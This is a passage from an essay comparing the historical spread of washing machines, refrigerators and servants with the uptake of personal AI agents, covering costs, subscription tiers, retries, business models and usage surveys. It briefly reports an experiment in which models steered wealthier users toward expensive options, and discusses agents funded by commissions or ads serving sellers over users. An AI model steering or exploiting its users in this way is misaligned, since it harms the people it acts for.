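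These policies slowed the spread of appliances but did not stop it. The number of British households with a refrigerator rose from 6.3 million in 1964 to 11.2 million in 1969, according to government estimates in Hansard, the record of Parliament, even though the purchase tax went up from 25 to 36 percent. Rising wages probably explain much of the growth. In 1973 the government replaced the purchase tax with a value-added tax, which started at 10 percent of the retail price. Scott and Pavlisa argue that lower taxes and easier credit did more than cheaper production to make the machines affordable, since manufacturers' pre-tax prices for washing machines, adjusted for inflation, changed little from 1954 to 1973.

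### Renters and shared laundries

Where a family lived could matter as much as its income. Among New England families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500 in the 1930s, 8 percent of those in the largest cities had a powered washing machine, compared with 37 percent in large cities, 54 percent in medium-sized ones and 64 percent in small ones. Scott attributes the difference to a lack of space, since many city apartments had no basement or large kitchen. The machines of the time needed rinse tubs next to them, which could triple the room they took up.

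Renters may also need the landlord's permission to alter the plumbing, and may move before the machine has paid for itself. In Britain in 1953, 23 percent of households that owned their home outright had a washing machine, compared with 8 percent of private renters. Owners were richer on average, but in Scott and Pavlisa's analysis of households from 1969 to 1981, private renters were still less likely to have a washing machine after allowing for income, household size and number of rooms.

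Washing machine ownership figures understate how many households had help with laundry, because some used commercial laundries or shared machines. In 1928, about nine million American families used commercial laundries, while fewer than six million homes had an electric washer. Only 9 percent of Danish homes had their own washing machine in 1959, partly because apartment buildings in the cities usually had a shared one. In Britain in 1980, private renters were more than twice as likely as other households to use a laundry or laundrette.

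Using a shared laundry still takes time and means walking there with a heavy bag, and refrigerators are hard to share. Agents should be easier to share than either, since a library or advice center could run one for many people. Unlike laundrette customers, these people would have to trust the center with their passwords and bank details.

### Wires and pipes first

Peru offers a rough test of the threshold model. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) finds that the import price of a refrigerator fell by about 74 percent relative to average income between 1994 and 2017. In 1993, 27 percent of Peruvian households owned a refrigerator. If those were the richest households, and incomes had the same spread as in the example above, the fall in price should have raised ownership to about 86 percent. By 2017, ownership had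 reached only 49 percent.

Import prices differ from shop prices, and Peruvian incomes may be more unequal than the example assumes. But greater inequality would explain only part of the shortfall. Many homes also had no electricity to run a refrigerator. Medina and colleagues find that appliance ownership rose faster in regions where more homes already had electricity and running water when prices began to fall. The difference was greatest among younger households, which had more years ahead to use a machine.

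In the 1930s, around nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only around one in ten farms did. A mile of wire reached dozens of customers in a city and perhaps three in the countryside, so power companies either didn't build lines to farms or asked farmers to pay for them. Farm families still wanted the machines. In the mid-1930s, sales of gasoline-powered washing machines, which suited homes without electricity, grew much faster than sales of electric ones.

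Cheaper appliances alone could not electrify farms, because no single family could afford the power line to its house. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest to cooperatives that farmers formed to build and run their own lines. It could also finance house wiring, plumbing and appliances. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. Many would have got it without the program, since private companies were extending their lines too, but probably years later.

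The agency also measured how electricity changed laundry work. Greenwood and colleagues describe its 1945–46 study of 12 farm wives, in which the only detailed results are for a Mrs. Verett. She took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load by the old method and 41 minutes with electrical equipment. Her ironing time fell from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters. These are one woman's times, measured by an agency that promoted electricity, so they are weak evidence of how much time electricity saved. Mrs. Verett already had a gasoline-powered washing machine when she did the slower wash, but without piped hot water, washing still took her half a day. With electricity she gained a dryer, an electric washer and iron, and a water system with a heater.

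An agent also needs things that a cheaper subscription doesn't provide, such as a reliable internet connection, a bank account and websites that let software act for a customer. Someone whose landlord takes only cash and whose benefits office takes only paper forms can delegate much less to an agent, however good it is. Rural electrification suggests that governments might do more to help poorer people benefit from agents by removing these obstacles than by paying for subscriptions.

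### Why television spread faster than the dishwasher

Appliances for entertainment spread faster than appliances for housework. Television went from 47 percent of American homes in 1953 to 99 percent in 1971, while the clothes dryer went from 4 percent to 45 and the dishwasher from 3 to 27, according to figures pauluk copied. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, found this pattern in both the United States and Britain from the 1920s onward.

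Bowden and Offer give several reasons why entertainment devices spread faster than housework appliances. Entertainment devices improved quickly, became cheaper, and met a "compelling need" for stimulation. The whole family could also enjoy a device such as a television every evening, whereas a housework appliance such as a washing machine shortened an unpleasant day for one woman, who may not have controlled the money.

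Scott and Pavlisa's data for 1953 give some support to the last point. An extra £100 in a wife's yearly earnings was associated with a 1.9-percentage-point higher chance that the household had a washing machine, compared with 0.8 points for an extra £100 in her husband's. Women who earned may have had more say in what the household bought, or families may have used machines to replace the hours a working wife no longer had for housework. The second explanation fits better, since the wife's share of the couple's earnings made no detectable difference. The estimates also can't rule out that having a machine helped some wives take a job.

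If people choose AI in the same way, products that entertain them may spread faster than products that do their paperwork, even though the paperwork products save more time. The person who handles the school forms and insurance claims may also want an agent more than the person who pays for the subscriptions does. Unlike in the 1950s, a single purchase can cover both entertainment and errands, so a household that subscribes for entertainment might also get help with errands.

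### Why one machine is usually enough

In the EIA's survey, seven in ten homes with a washing machine run between one and four loads a week, and fewer than one in a hundred run more than 15, so the machine is idle most of the time. The survey doesn't count second machines. Buying one would let a family wash two loads at once, but somebody would still have to sort, carry and fold both.

Greenwood and colleagues' model expresses this limit as

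*n* = min(*d*, ζ*h*)

Here *n* is the amount of housework the family gets done, *d* is its stock of appliances, *h* is the time someone spends on housework, and ζ is how much each hour can achieve. The smaller of the two terms determines *n*. Once a family has enough machines for the hours it puts in, doubling *d* doesn't get more housework done. Real households are a little more flexible, but the formula is close to how laundry works.

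Microwaves follow the same pattern. Only 4 percent of American homes have more than one, and the share is 7 percent even among homes with incomes of $200,000 or more. A second refrigerator is more useful because it adds storage, and the share of homes with at least two rose from 30 percent in 2015 to 34 percent in 2020, according to Electrical Contractor. But the second usually holds extra drinks or a holiday turkey, which matters less than keeping the milk from spoiling, as the first does.

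Rich households spend their extra money on nicer machines. About half of the washers in homes with incomes of $200,000 or more are front-loading, compared with about a fifth in homes with incomes under $10,000. A fifth of the richest homes also have a wine chiller. These machines don't get clothes much cleaner or keep food much safer than one basic machine of each kind would.

A household might have use for more agents than washing machines, because agents can keep working while their owner is asleep. Ten agents could chase ten refunds at once, but most families don't have ten refunds to chase, and they have only one tax return to file. For work like this, a second or third agent should add little once the first can do the job properly. A household trying to outbid its neighbors for a house has no such limit on how many agents it could use.

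## What a personal agent costs and what more money buys

An agent, like a servant, costs money for as long as it works, but that cost can fall, as the price of washing machines did. How widely agents spread depends partly on how fast the cost falls. The benefit to poorer households depends on whether a cheap agent does the job as well as an expensive one.

### What one errand costs

Besides its survey about a perfect assistant, OpenAI's LifeVal project includes a benchmark that tests real models on 169 everyday tasks, such as finding childcare, ordering groceries and filling in an application for food assistance. Park (2026), writing on the Korean programmers' forum PyTorchKR, extracted the cost figures behind OpenAI's charts. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, cost an estimated $20.04 per attempt. GPT-5.6, released two months earlier,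 got almost exactly the same score for $9.65.

These figures use the prices that OpenAI charges outside developers, so its own costs may be lower, but at these prices one $20.04 errand would use up a month of a $20 subscription. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began sending some of its dots' tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI also says that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. If that ratio holds at the highest effort setting, an attempt with Sol costs about $2.90, which would pay a human assistant on $20 an hour for less than nine minutes.

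In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The wholesale price of an American washing machine fell by about 60 percent from 1926 to 1939, a drop that would take less than five months at AI's rate.

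The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

Errands, which none of the five benchmarks tests, may get cheaper more slowly than exam answers. One reader of the article objected that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the price drop comes from AI companies selling at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a smaller drop, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

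OpenAI's own figures suggest that errands are getting cheaper quickly too. GPT-6.2 Sol appears to have cut the cost by a factor of three or four compared with GPT-5.6 in about four months, while a 13-fold yearly fall would mean a factor of 2.4 over the same period. Starting from GPT-6 Astra would exaggerate the fall, since GPT-5.6 already did as well for half the money. The comparison is rough because it mixes two sets of tasks and assumes that Sol does them about as well.

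### Why the best model stays expensive

A given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, but the best ability on sale does not. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform better when users spend more on running them. So even when matching last year's top score costs almost nothing, reaching this year's takes a great deal of computing power. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or gone up for this reason, often to surprisingly high levels.

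Computing power is also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for chips still exceeds supply. Even so, agents could become far more common than servants were. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon be running if they all use cheap models. That is roughly one for every four people alive, compared with one servant for every 50 people in the United States in 1900. However, households have to compete for computing power with businesses, which will use many of these agents.

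An expensive model is worth paying for only if it does errands better. On OpenAI's everyday tasks, the average score rose from 49.3 percent for a December 2025 model to 73.0, 77.4, 80.0 and then 80.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Each gain was smaller than the one before, as would happen if errands were becoming like laundry, where an ordinary machine does almost as well as the best. Sharp and colleagues write that a "good-enough tier" may serve for most basic uses once the gains from better models taper off.

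But the scores may also have flattened because the remaining tasks are very hard, and a future model may manage them. OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks or its grading method, so outsiders can't tell. The 80.6 percent score is an average that may include partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the model finished four errands out of five.

### What the subscriptions buy

When dots launched on September 29, 2026, individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month. OpenAI added them to the $20 plan only about two months later, on December 2. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people used them. The $100 subscribers were therefore also testing the product for everyone else, much as early buyers of appliances did.

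The table shows each plan's cost as a share of three household incomes. The middle income, $85,000, is close to the US median. The prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

| Plan | Price per month | Includes a dot | Share of $20,000 | Share of $85,000 | Share of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Go | $8 | No | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
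| Plus | $20 | Yes | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Yes | 6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Yes | 12% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Yes | 30% | 7.1% | 2.4% |

A median-income family would spend about the same share of its income on the $500 plan as middle-class Londoners spent on servants' wages around 1900. The $20 plan is closer in cost to an appliance. A household willing to spend 1 percent of its income on an agent would need $24,000 a year to afford the $20 plan, $120,000 for the $100 plan and $600,000 for the $500 plan.

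In September 2026, according to the price-comparison site Toolradar, ChatGPT's free and $8 plans used GPT-5.6 Luna for chat, Plus added the stronger Sol, and the more expensive plans added Sol Pro. Customers who pay more may also get more use per dollar. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) reported in April that the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as Plus for ten times the price, though OpenAI has since changed the allowances.

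Much of what the most expensive plan adds is of little use for household errands. Of the three Pro plans, only the $500 one includes Ultrafast, a high-speed mode that uses up the allowance eight times as quickly. The extra speed is very useful to a programmer waiting for code, but it hardly affects when a refund arrives, because that depends on the shop.

Usage limits could matter more to a household than speed. Unlike a washing machine, an agent can stop working midweek because its owner used it heavily in the first few days. In November, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared to tighten the weekly limit on its agent, Grok Bot. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reports that one customer ran out four days early. Someone who relies on an agent to watch for a benefits deadline could miss the deadline if this happened to them.

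### Is an agent a tool or a member of staff?

Sharp and colleagues sort the differences between users into availability, quality and quantity. On availability, people in Britain couldn't subscribe to a dot at any price until December 2026. Now they can, and the remaining obstacles are money and skill.

One part of an agent's quality can improve without the others. As models get cheaper, a basic agent may reason as well as an expensive one but still lack access to the systems of a bank or an airline, whose owners decide which agents to let in. Several limited agents sometimes outperform one better agent. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to spread widely but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal.

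They also argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act on a person's behalf. Someone with many agents is more like a manager with a staff than a worker with a better tool, and those agents can bid and negotiate against other people's agents.

This is plainly true of agents compared with refrigerators, but less true compared with servants. A butler was a delegate too, and a rich family could always send its lawyer to argue with someone who had none. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large gaps in access to legal and financial advice. Software that competes for its owner isn't entirely new either, since eBay has long bid automatically for buyers, up to a maximum they set. A delegate that can do many kinds of errand for a few dollars each is new.

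The workforce comparison fits household work less well because the owner's attention is limited. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software. Twenty agents would bring roughly 20 times as many requests to read and answer. The owner's time would then limit how much gets done, as it does with a second washing machine. The owner could stop checking the requests, but would then have to trust all 20 agents.

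OpenAI included one dot with each Pro subscription at launch and said it would sell more later. Demand for extra agents may come mainly from work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers run up bills as high as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

### When it pays to try again

Even a household with a single errand might want several agents to attempt it, in case the first one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

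1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 99.9 percent chance in 20.

Repeated attempts cost less than they seem to, because the household can stop at the first success. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the cheap agent needs 3.3 attempts on average. Suppose a better agent succeeds 80 percent of the time but costs seven times as much per attempt. It needs 1.25 attempts on average, which cost as much as 8.75 attempts by the cheap agent. The cheap agent is therefore the better buy if failures do no harm and someone can recognize a success.

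Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that fails to cancel a gym membership because the gym accepts only letters will fail the same way tomorrow. The next table compares three cases in which a single attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. In the first, attempts are independent. In the second, half of all errands are impossible for the agent, and each attempt at the rest succeeds 60 percent of the time. In the third, every attempt at a given errand has the same result.

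| Attempts | Independent | Half the errands impossible | Every attempt the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% | 30% |

If half the errands are impossible, the first few retries help and the rest add almost nothing. Copies of one agent, with the same model and information, are likely to fail at many of the same errands. Studies cited by Sharp and colleagues find that the returns from adding agents can fall sharply when the agents are very alike, and that teams with different models or tools do better. Three $20 subscriptions from different companies would cost less than one $100 plan and might well succeed more often, so this advantage need not be limited to the rich.

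Retrying also requires a way to tell success from failure. A user can easily check whether a refund arrived or a flight is cheaper, but it is much harder to know whether an agent chose the right health insurance. If 20 agents recommend 20 policies and the user picks one at random, the chance of getting a good one is the same as with a single agent.

The user could take the majority answer, but that helps only if each agent is usually right. On a yes-or-no question, if five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If each is right only 30 percent of the time, the majority is right 16 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one agent.

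An imperfect checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If an agent succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, and the checker accepts every success but also 5 percent of failures, about one accepted result in ten is wrong, however many attempts the agent makes. Some errands also allow only one try. For example, a hospital that receives five different letters disputing the same bill may take none of them seriously.

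### Who pays for a cheap agent

The media scholar Dave Karpf doubted that most people would ever have an agent, because nobody had explained how "digital butlers" would make money. *On AI agents* (Karpf, 2024) discusses the journalist Ezra Klein's example of an agent that plans a dragon-themed party for a five-year-old, ordering the cake, reserving the room and sending the invitations. Rich people have staff for such tasks. Technologists had been promising everyone else a software version since the early 1990s, but people got Facebook's feed, which keeps them on the site, and Amazon's recommendations, which sell them more products. Karpf calls these "digital sales associates". He expected that either someone would subsidize agents, for instance by reselling users' personal data, or agents would become a luxury.

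His forecast of a luxury product looks wrong so far. A dot costs $20 a month, and Grok Bot has 800,000 paid weekly users (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). His doubts about the business model have held up better. Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Wright, 2026, *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*).

Other companies have had similar trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular third-party agent tool, and moved that use to pay-as-you-go billing. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026, though the company has many expenses besides dots.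 For now, investors are probably covering part of the cost of cheap agents.

Falling costs could make today's prices sustainable. With costs falling 47 percent a quarter, an agent that costs its provider $40 a month to run would cost about $21 three months later, if the customer gave it no more to do. But customers tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper or better, and a flat subscription gives them no reason to limit their use. If costs fall too slowly, providers will have to raise prices, tighten usage limits or find someone else to pay.

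Advertisers could help pay for personal agents. In April, Fritz AI reported that ChatGPT's free and $8 plans in the United States had ads but Plus did not. Dots start at Plus, so OpenAI's ad-supported customers do not have them. Agents could also earn commissions. One of Karpf's readers suggested that an agent could take a percentage of everything it buys, as delivery apps do with restaurant meals. ChatGPT's Wallet feature, which lets a dot make purchases, would put OpenAI in a good position to charge shops such a fee.

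An agent funded by commissions has an incentive to serve the seller instead of the user. At a 5 percent commission, it would earn $30 from the $601 business-class ticket to Chicago in the steering experiment described earlier, and less than $5 from the $91 seat. The models in that experiment steered wealthier users to expensive options even though they earned no commission. Advertising creates a similar conflict and makes information about the user more valuable. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account has far more of that information than a social network does.

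Commissions would also affect which errands the agent does well. The provider earns money when the agent books a hotel, but nothing when it claims food assistance, disputes a hospital bill or advises someone to keep their old phone. The errands that earn nothing may be the most valuable ones for a poor household, so a free agent could be excellent at shopping but bad at the paperwork its users most need.

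Subscriptions give providers better but imperfect incentives. The provider collects the same $20 whether the agent tries once or five times, so it saves money when the agent gives up early or uses a weaker model. Customers may not notice. In Anthropic's marketplace, people with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as other people rated theirs.

### Running an agent at home

Someone who wants sole control of an agent can download a model and run it on their own computer. As with a household appliance, they make one large purchase and then pay for electricity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind by a year or less.

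A one-year lag makes a large difference for errands. If home models also trail the best models by a year on OpenAI's everyday tasks, a home model at the end of 2026 would score about as well as GPT-5.2 did in December 2025, which was 49.3 percent. Today's best models score over 80 percent, which a home model would match by the end of 2027.

A downloaded model is also only part of an agent. It still needs software that lets it use a browser, email and bank accounts, and someone to set this up and fix it when a website changes. Sharp and colleagues point out that free weights remove one obstacle, but people with more computing power and expertise still have an advantage. The families who would benefit most from saving $20 a month are unlikely to own a powerful graphics card.

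Most people are more likely to benefit from downloadable models indirectly. Any company can rent computers and sell access to such a model, which limits how much OpenAI or xAI can charge for abilities that are a year old. A library could use one of these models to offer its visitors a shared agent, but it couldn't use a ChatGPT Pro subscription, because OpenAI prohibits subscribers from sharing their login details or reselling access.

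## Who uses AI agents so far

About half of American adults use an AI chatbot, but only about 3 percent of households pay for AI, and about 5 percent of adults had used an agent by March 2026. Most surveys of "AI use" measure chatbot use, so they are a poor guide to who has an agent.

### Chatbots, paid plans and agents

Estimates of chatbot use depend on the survey question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports how many people say they ever use a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures personal use among working-age adults. The highest estimate comes from a trade association of technology companies and counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*).

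Two polls asked about use in the past week, one in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) and one by Ipsos with the research group Epoch AI (Ipsos, 2026). Their results differ by 15 percentage points. Use was growing, but two months of growth probably can't explain the whole gap, so differences in wording and sampling must matter too.

| What people reported | Share | Who answered | When |
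|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used generative AI (Wham) | 75% | US adults | Published November 2026 |
| Used a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson) | 65% | US adults | May 2026 |
| Use generative AI outside work (Bick and colleagues) | 55% | US adults aged 18–64 | April–June 2026 |
| Used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos) | 50% | 2,021 US adults | March 2026 |
| Ever use a chatbot (Gottfried and colleagues) | 49% | 5,119 US adults | February 2026 |
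| Have ever used an agent (Ipsos) | about 5% | 2,021 US adults | March 2026 |

The figure for agents is the least reliable. Ipsos showed people who had used AI in the past week a list of ways to use it, and 9 percent said they had used "an AI system that autonomously completed tasks" at least once. That is only about 90 people, too few to compare rich and poor. The poll also predates OpenAI's dots, so the share is probably higher now. Still, a successful agent can reach only a small share of people. Even if all of Grok Bot's 800,000 paid weekly users were American, they would be 0.3 percent of the country's adults.

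crypto.news reports that the Bank of America Institute analyzed nearly 70 million consumer accounts and found that about 3 percent of households pay for AI, with a median payment of $20 a month. The number of paying households grew by only about 10 percent in the year to February, according to Michigan Public (2026). At that pace, it would take 24 years for the share to rise from 3 percent to 30 percent. But people have had a new reason to pay since December, when OpenAI added dots to its $20 plan.

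Somewhat more people told Ipsos that they pay for AI. Four percent paid for ChatGPT themselves and 5 percent paid for Microsoft's Copilot, although some of the Copilot group may only have bought Microsoft's office software, which can include it. Another 10 percent had Copilot through an employer or school.

### Income, education and age

Gottfried and colleagues found that 41 percent of lower-income adults use a chatbot, compared with 49 percent of middle-income and 66 percent of upper-income adults. For a household of three, "lower" means an income below $51,900 and "upper" means one above $155,600, after adjusting for local prices.

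The Census Bureau found a larger gap in June 2025, when it asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), the share was 40 percent for households with incomes under $25,000 and 77 percent for those with $150,000 or more. The gap may be larger partly because these brackets are further apart than Pew's, and because richer households tend to have more members, only one of whom needed to have used AI.

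Chatbot use varies more with age than with income. In the Pew survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 use a chatbot, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Many older people have medical bills and insurance forms to deal with, so the group that uses AI least includes many who could use an agent's help.

AI use also rises with education. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC surveyed about 1,100 adults in November 2025 on how often they used AI for personal activities. Half of those with no more than a high school education used it at least occasionally, compared with 78 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. In April the figures had been 39 and 59 percent, so the gap grew from 20 to 28 points, though some of that growth could be chance because the samples were small.

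People with degrees also tend to earn more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of education and income. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* uses regressions on Census data from 7,209 adults to separate them. Education and income both strongly predict whether someone uses AI at all. Among users, education and age predict how many different things they use it for, while income hardly matters. If agents follow this pattern, cheaper subscriptions would help people start using them, but people with less education might still delegate fewer kinds of tasks to them.

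Richer and poorer Americans also use different products. Epoch AI pooled three polls from March and April 2026 and compared each service's weekly users with the population. Half of American adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, and these adults make up 80 percent of Claude's users, 60 percent of ChatGPT's and 37 percent of Meta AI's. They are about 1.7 times as likely to use ChatGPT as adults in households with incomes below $50,000, and about six times as likely to use Claude, although the polls included only 201 Claude users. Adults in the lower-income group are nearly twice as likely to use Meta AI.

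Meta AI probably reaches poorer households because it sits inside apps they already have. In the March poll, 55 percent of its users had used it within WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. An agent could spread the same way, without anyone having to seek it out. Poorer households might then get agents as early as richer ones, but because Meta makes its money mainly from advertising, those agents might partly serve advertisers.

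The best usage data on AI agents come from Perplexity, an AI search company. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers analyzed hundreds of millions of queries and found that more than 70 percent of users of Perplexity's agent worked in digital or knowledge-intensive fields. The agent had the fewest users in fields that involve physical work, such as agriculture. These were early adopters of one product, and many used it for their jobs, so household users may differ.

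### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31 percent in the United States.

Microsoft derives these estimates from activity on its own platforms and adjusts for its market share and each country's internet access. They seem too low for the United States, where 51 percent of working-age adults told Bick and colleagues that they used AI outside work in the same quarter. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft has too little data for many African countries and substitutes a regional average. Broad comparisons are therefore safer than any one country's figure.

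| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98% | 89% |
| Use the internet | 90% | 66% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70% | 48% |
| Used generative AI, early 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Used generative AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Microsoft emphasizes the widening gap in AI use between the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South, which grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in less than a year. But use rose by nearly a fifth in both groups, and when growth rates are similar, the group that started ahead gains more points. As with appliances, a widening gap is weak evidence that poorer countries will stay behind.

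Internet access could account for about half of the gap. The Global South has about 23 AI users for every 100 internet users. If that ratio held and internet access rose to the Global North's level, AI use in the Global South would rise from 15 percent to about 21 percent. This is a generous estimate, since people still offline may be less interested in AI than those already connected.

Language also affects who uses AI. On one standard test, a 2023 model scored 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese. By August 2025, on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people using AI in Japan then rose by about a third in under a year, and South Korea's rose by 43 percent. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to better language skills, but new national policies and other product improvements arrived at around the same time.

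### How chatbots compare with appliances

Chatbots have spread faster than even the microwave did. In July 2023, Pew found that 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. By February 2026, 44 percent were using it, a gain of about 10 points a year, compared with about 7 points a year for microwave ownership during the 1980s. The difference may be larger, since Pew's 2023 question counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* estimates that Americans have taken up AI about twice as fast as they did smartphones.

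The income gap is also smaller than it was for many appliances partway through their spread. In the 1930s, well-off families in large Southern cities were about four times as likely as poor ones to have a refrigerator and ten times as likely to have a vacuum cleaner. In the Census Bureau's 2025 survey, the richest households were less than twice as likely as the poorest to have used AI. In the simple model of appliance buying, if half of families own a product, they are the richer half. Chatbot use is far from that pattern, so price can't be the main reason some people don't use them.

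But opening a free account takes a minute and requires no commitment, whereas a refrigerator cost weeks of pay. Free accounts also have limits, and a third of weekly users told Ipsos that at least once a month they had to wait before sending more messages. Paying for a plan is more like buying an appliance. Paid plans are in 3 percent of households, about the same share that had dishwashers in 1953. Subscribers are mostly richer and younger.

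People who try AI don't necessarily rely on it, whereas a family that bought a refrigerator used it every day. Of the people in the March poll who had used AI that week, a third had used it on only one day, and 62 percent had used it for just one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Verasight found that 21 percent of users had replaced at least one task they used to do themselves. Only 4.5 percent of respondents to the Census survey reported using AI instead of hiring a person, so AI, like many early washing machines, mostly isn't replacing hired help.

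However, Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. If even some of these people come to trust AI with errands, agents could spread much faster than paid plans have so far.

### What an agent needs besides a subscription

A washing machine was of little use in a home without piped water. An agent similarly needs a device and a connection, but it also needs permission to use its owner's accounts, which many people don't want to give. YouGov found that 56 percent of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and only 10 percent would let it spend $25 or more without asking. People who already used AI to find recipes were more willing, and only 34 percent of them refused entirely. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster,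 2026) also reports that people with more AI experience are more willing to hand over control.

NORC found that 35 percent of people with incomes under $30,000 trust information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 58 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Using AI may build trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. If use does build trust, groups that took up chatbots late will probably take up agents late as well.

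Poorer people may have good reason to be careful with AI agents. If an agent mistakenly spends $200, a family with savings is inconvenienced, but a family without savings could miss a rent payment. They can lower this risk by approving every purchase, but that takes time.

Some of the savings an agent finds also require spare cash. A year of car insurance may cost less if paid up front than monthly, or a flight may be cheaper if the family books today, but a household without the money can't take either offer, however good its agent is. Claiming a refund or a benefit doesn't require money first, so these errands should favor poorer households more than shopping does.

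Using an agent also takes skill in delegating, which includes choosing what to hand over, describing it and checking the result. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 18 percent of American adults, and 6 percent of those 65 and older, are very or extremely confident in using chatbots. Confidence isn't the same as skill, but people who doubt they can use a chatbot are unlikely to give one their bank details.

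Even people who delegate tasks to AI at work don't always save time. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that workers reported saving time on 53 percent of tasks when AI did most or all of the work, and on 37 percent when it did only part.

### The same agent in different hands

The same agent could be more useful to people who know more, or it could help people who know less the most by filling in what they lack. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence for both. Several studies inside companies found that AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. But users' results also depend on what they know about the subject, how they supervise the AI and whether they use it strategically.

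The company studies are more encouraging, but they may not apply to households. Sharp and colleagues tested tools that assist a worker, and they doubt that the result would hold for agents that run a whole process with little human input. The staff in such studies also shared an employer that chose the tool and the tasks, whereas nobody assigns tasks at home. Matt Rosenberg could challenge his hospital bill because he knew to ask for the billing codes. An agent that requested the codes unprompted would have helped a less informed patient more than it would have helped him, provided that the patient realized people can dispute hospital bills.

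The agent that would do the most to reduce inequality would therefore be one that notices problems without being asked. A dot already does this for shopping when it spots a price drop on a television. The same ability would be worth more to a poor family if it spotted a benefit they were eligible for but had never heard of.

### Employers, schools and public agents

Employers and schools already widen access to AI. Twice as many people have Copilot through an employer or school as pay for it themselves. But this access depends on having a job or being enrolled, so most retired people and many of the poorest don't get it. An employer's AI account is also a bad place to keep personal documents such as family medical bills.

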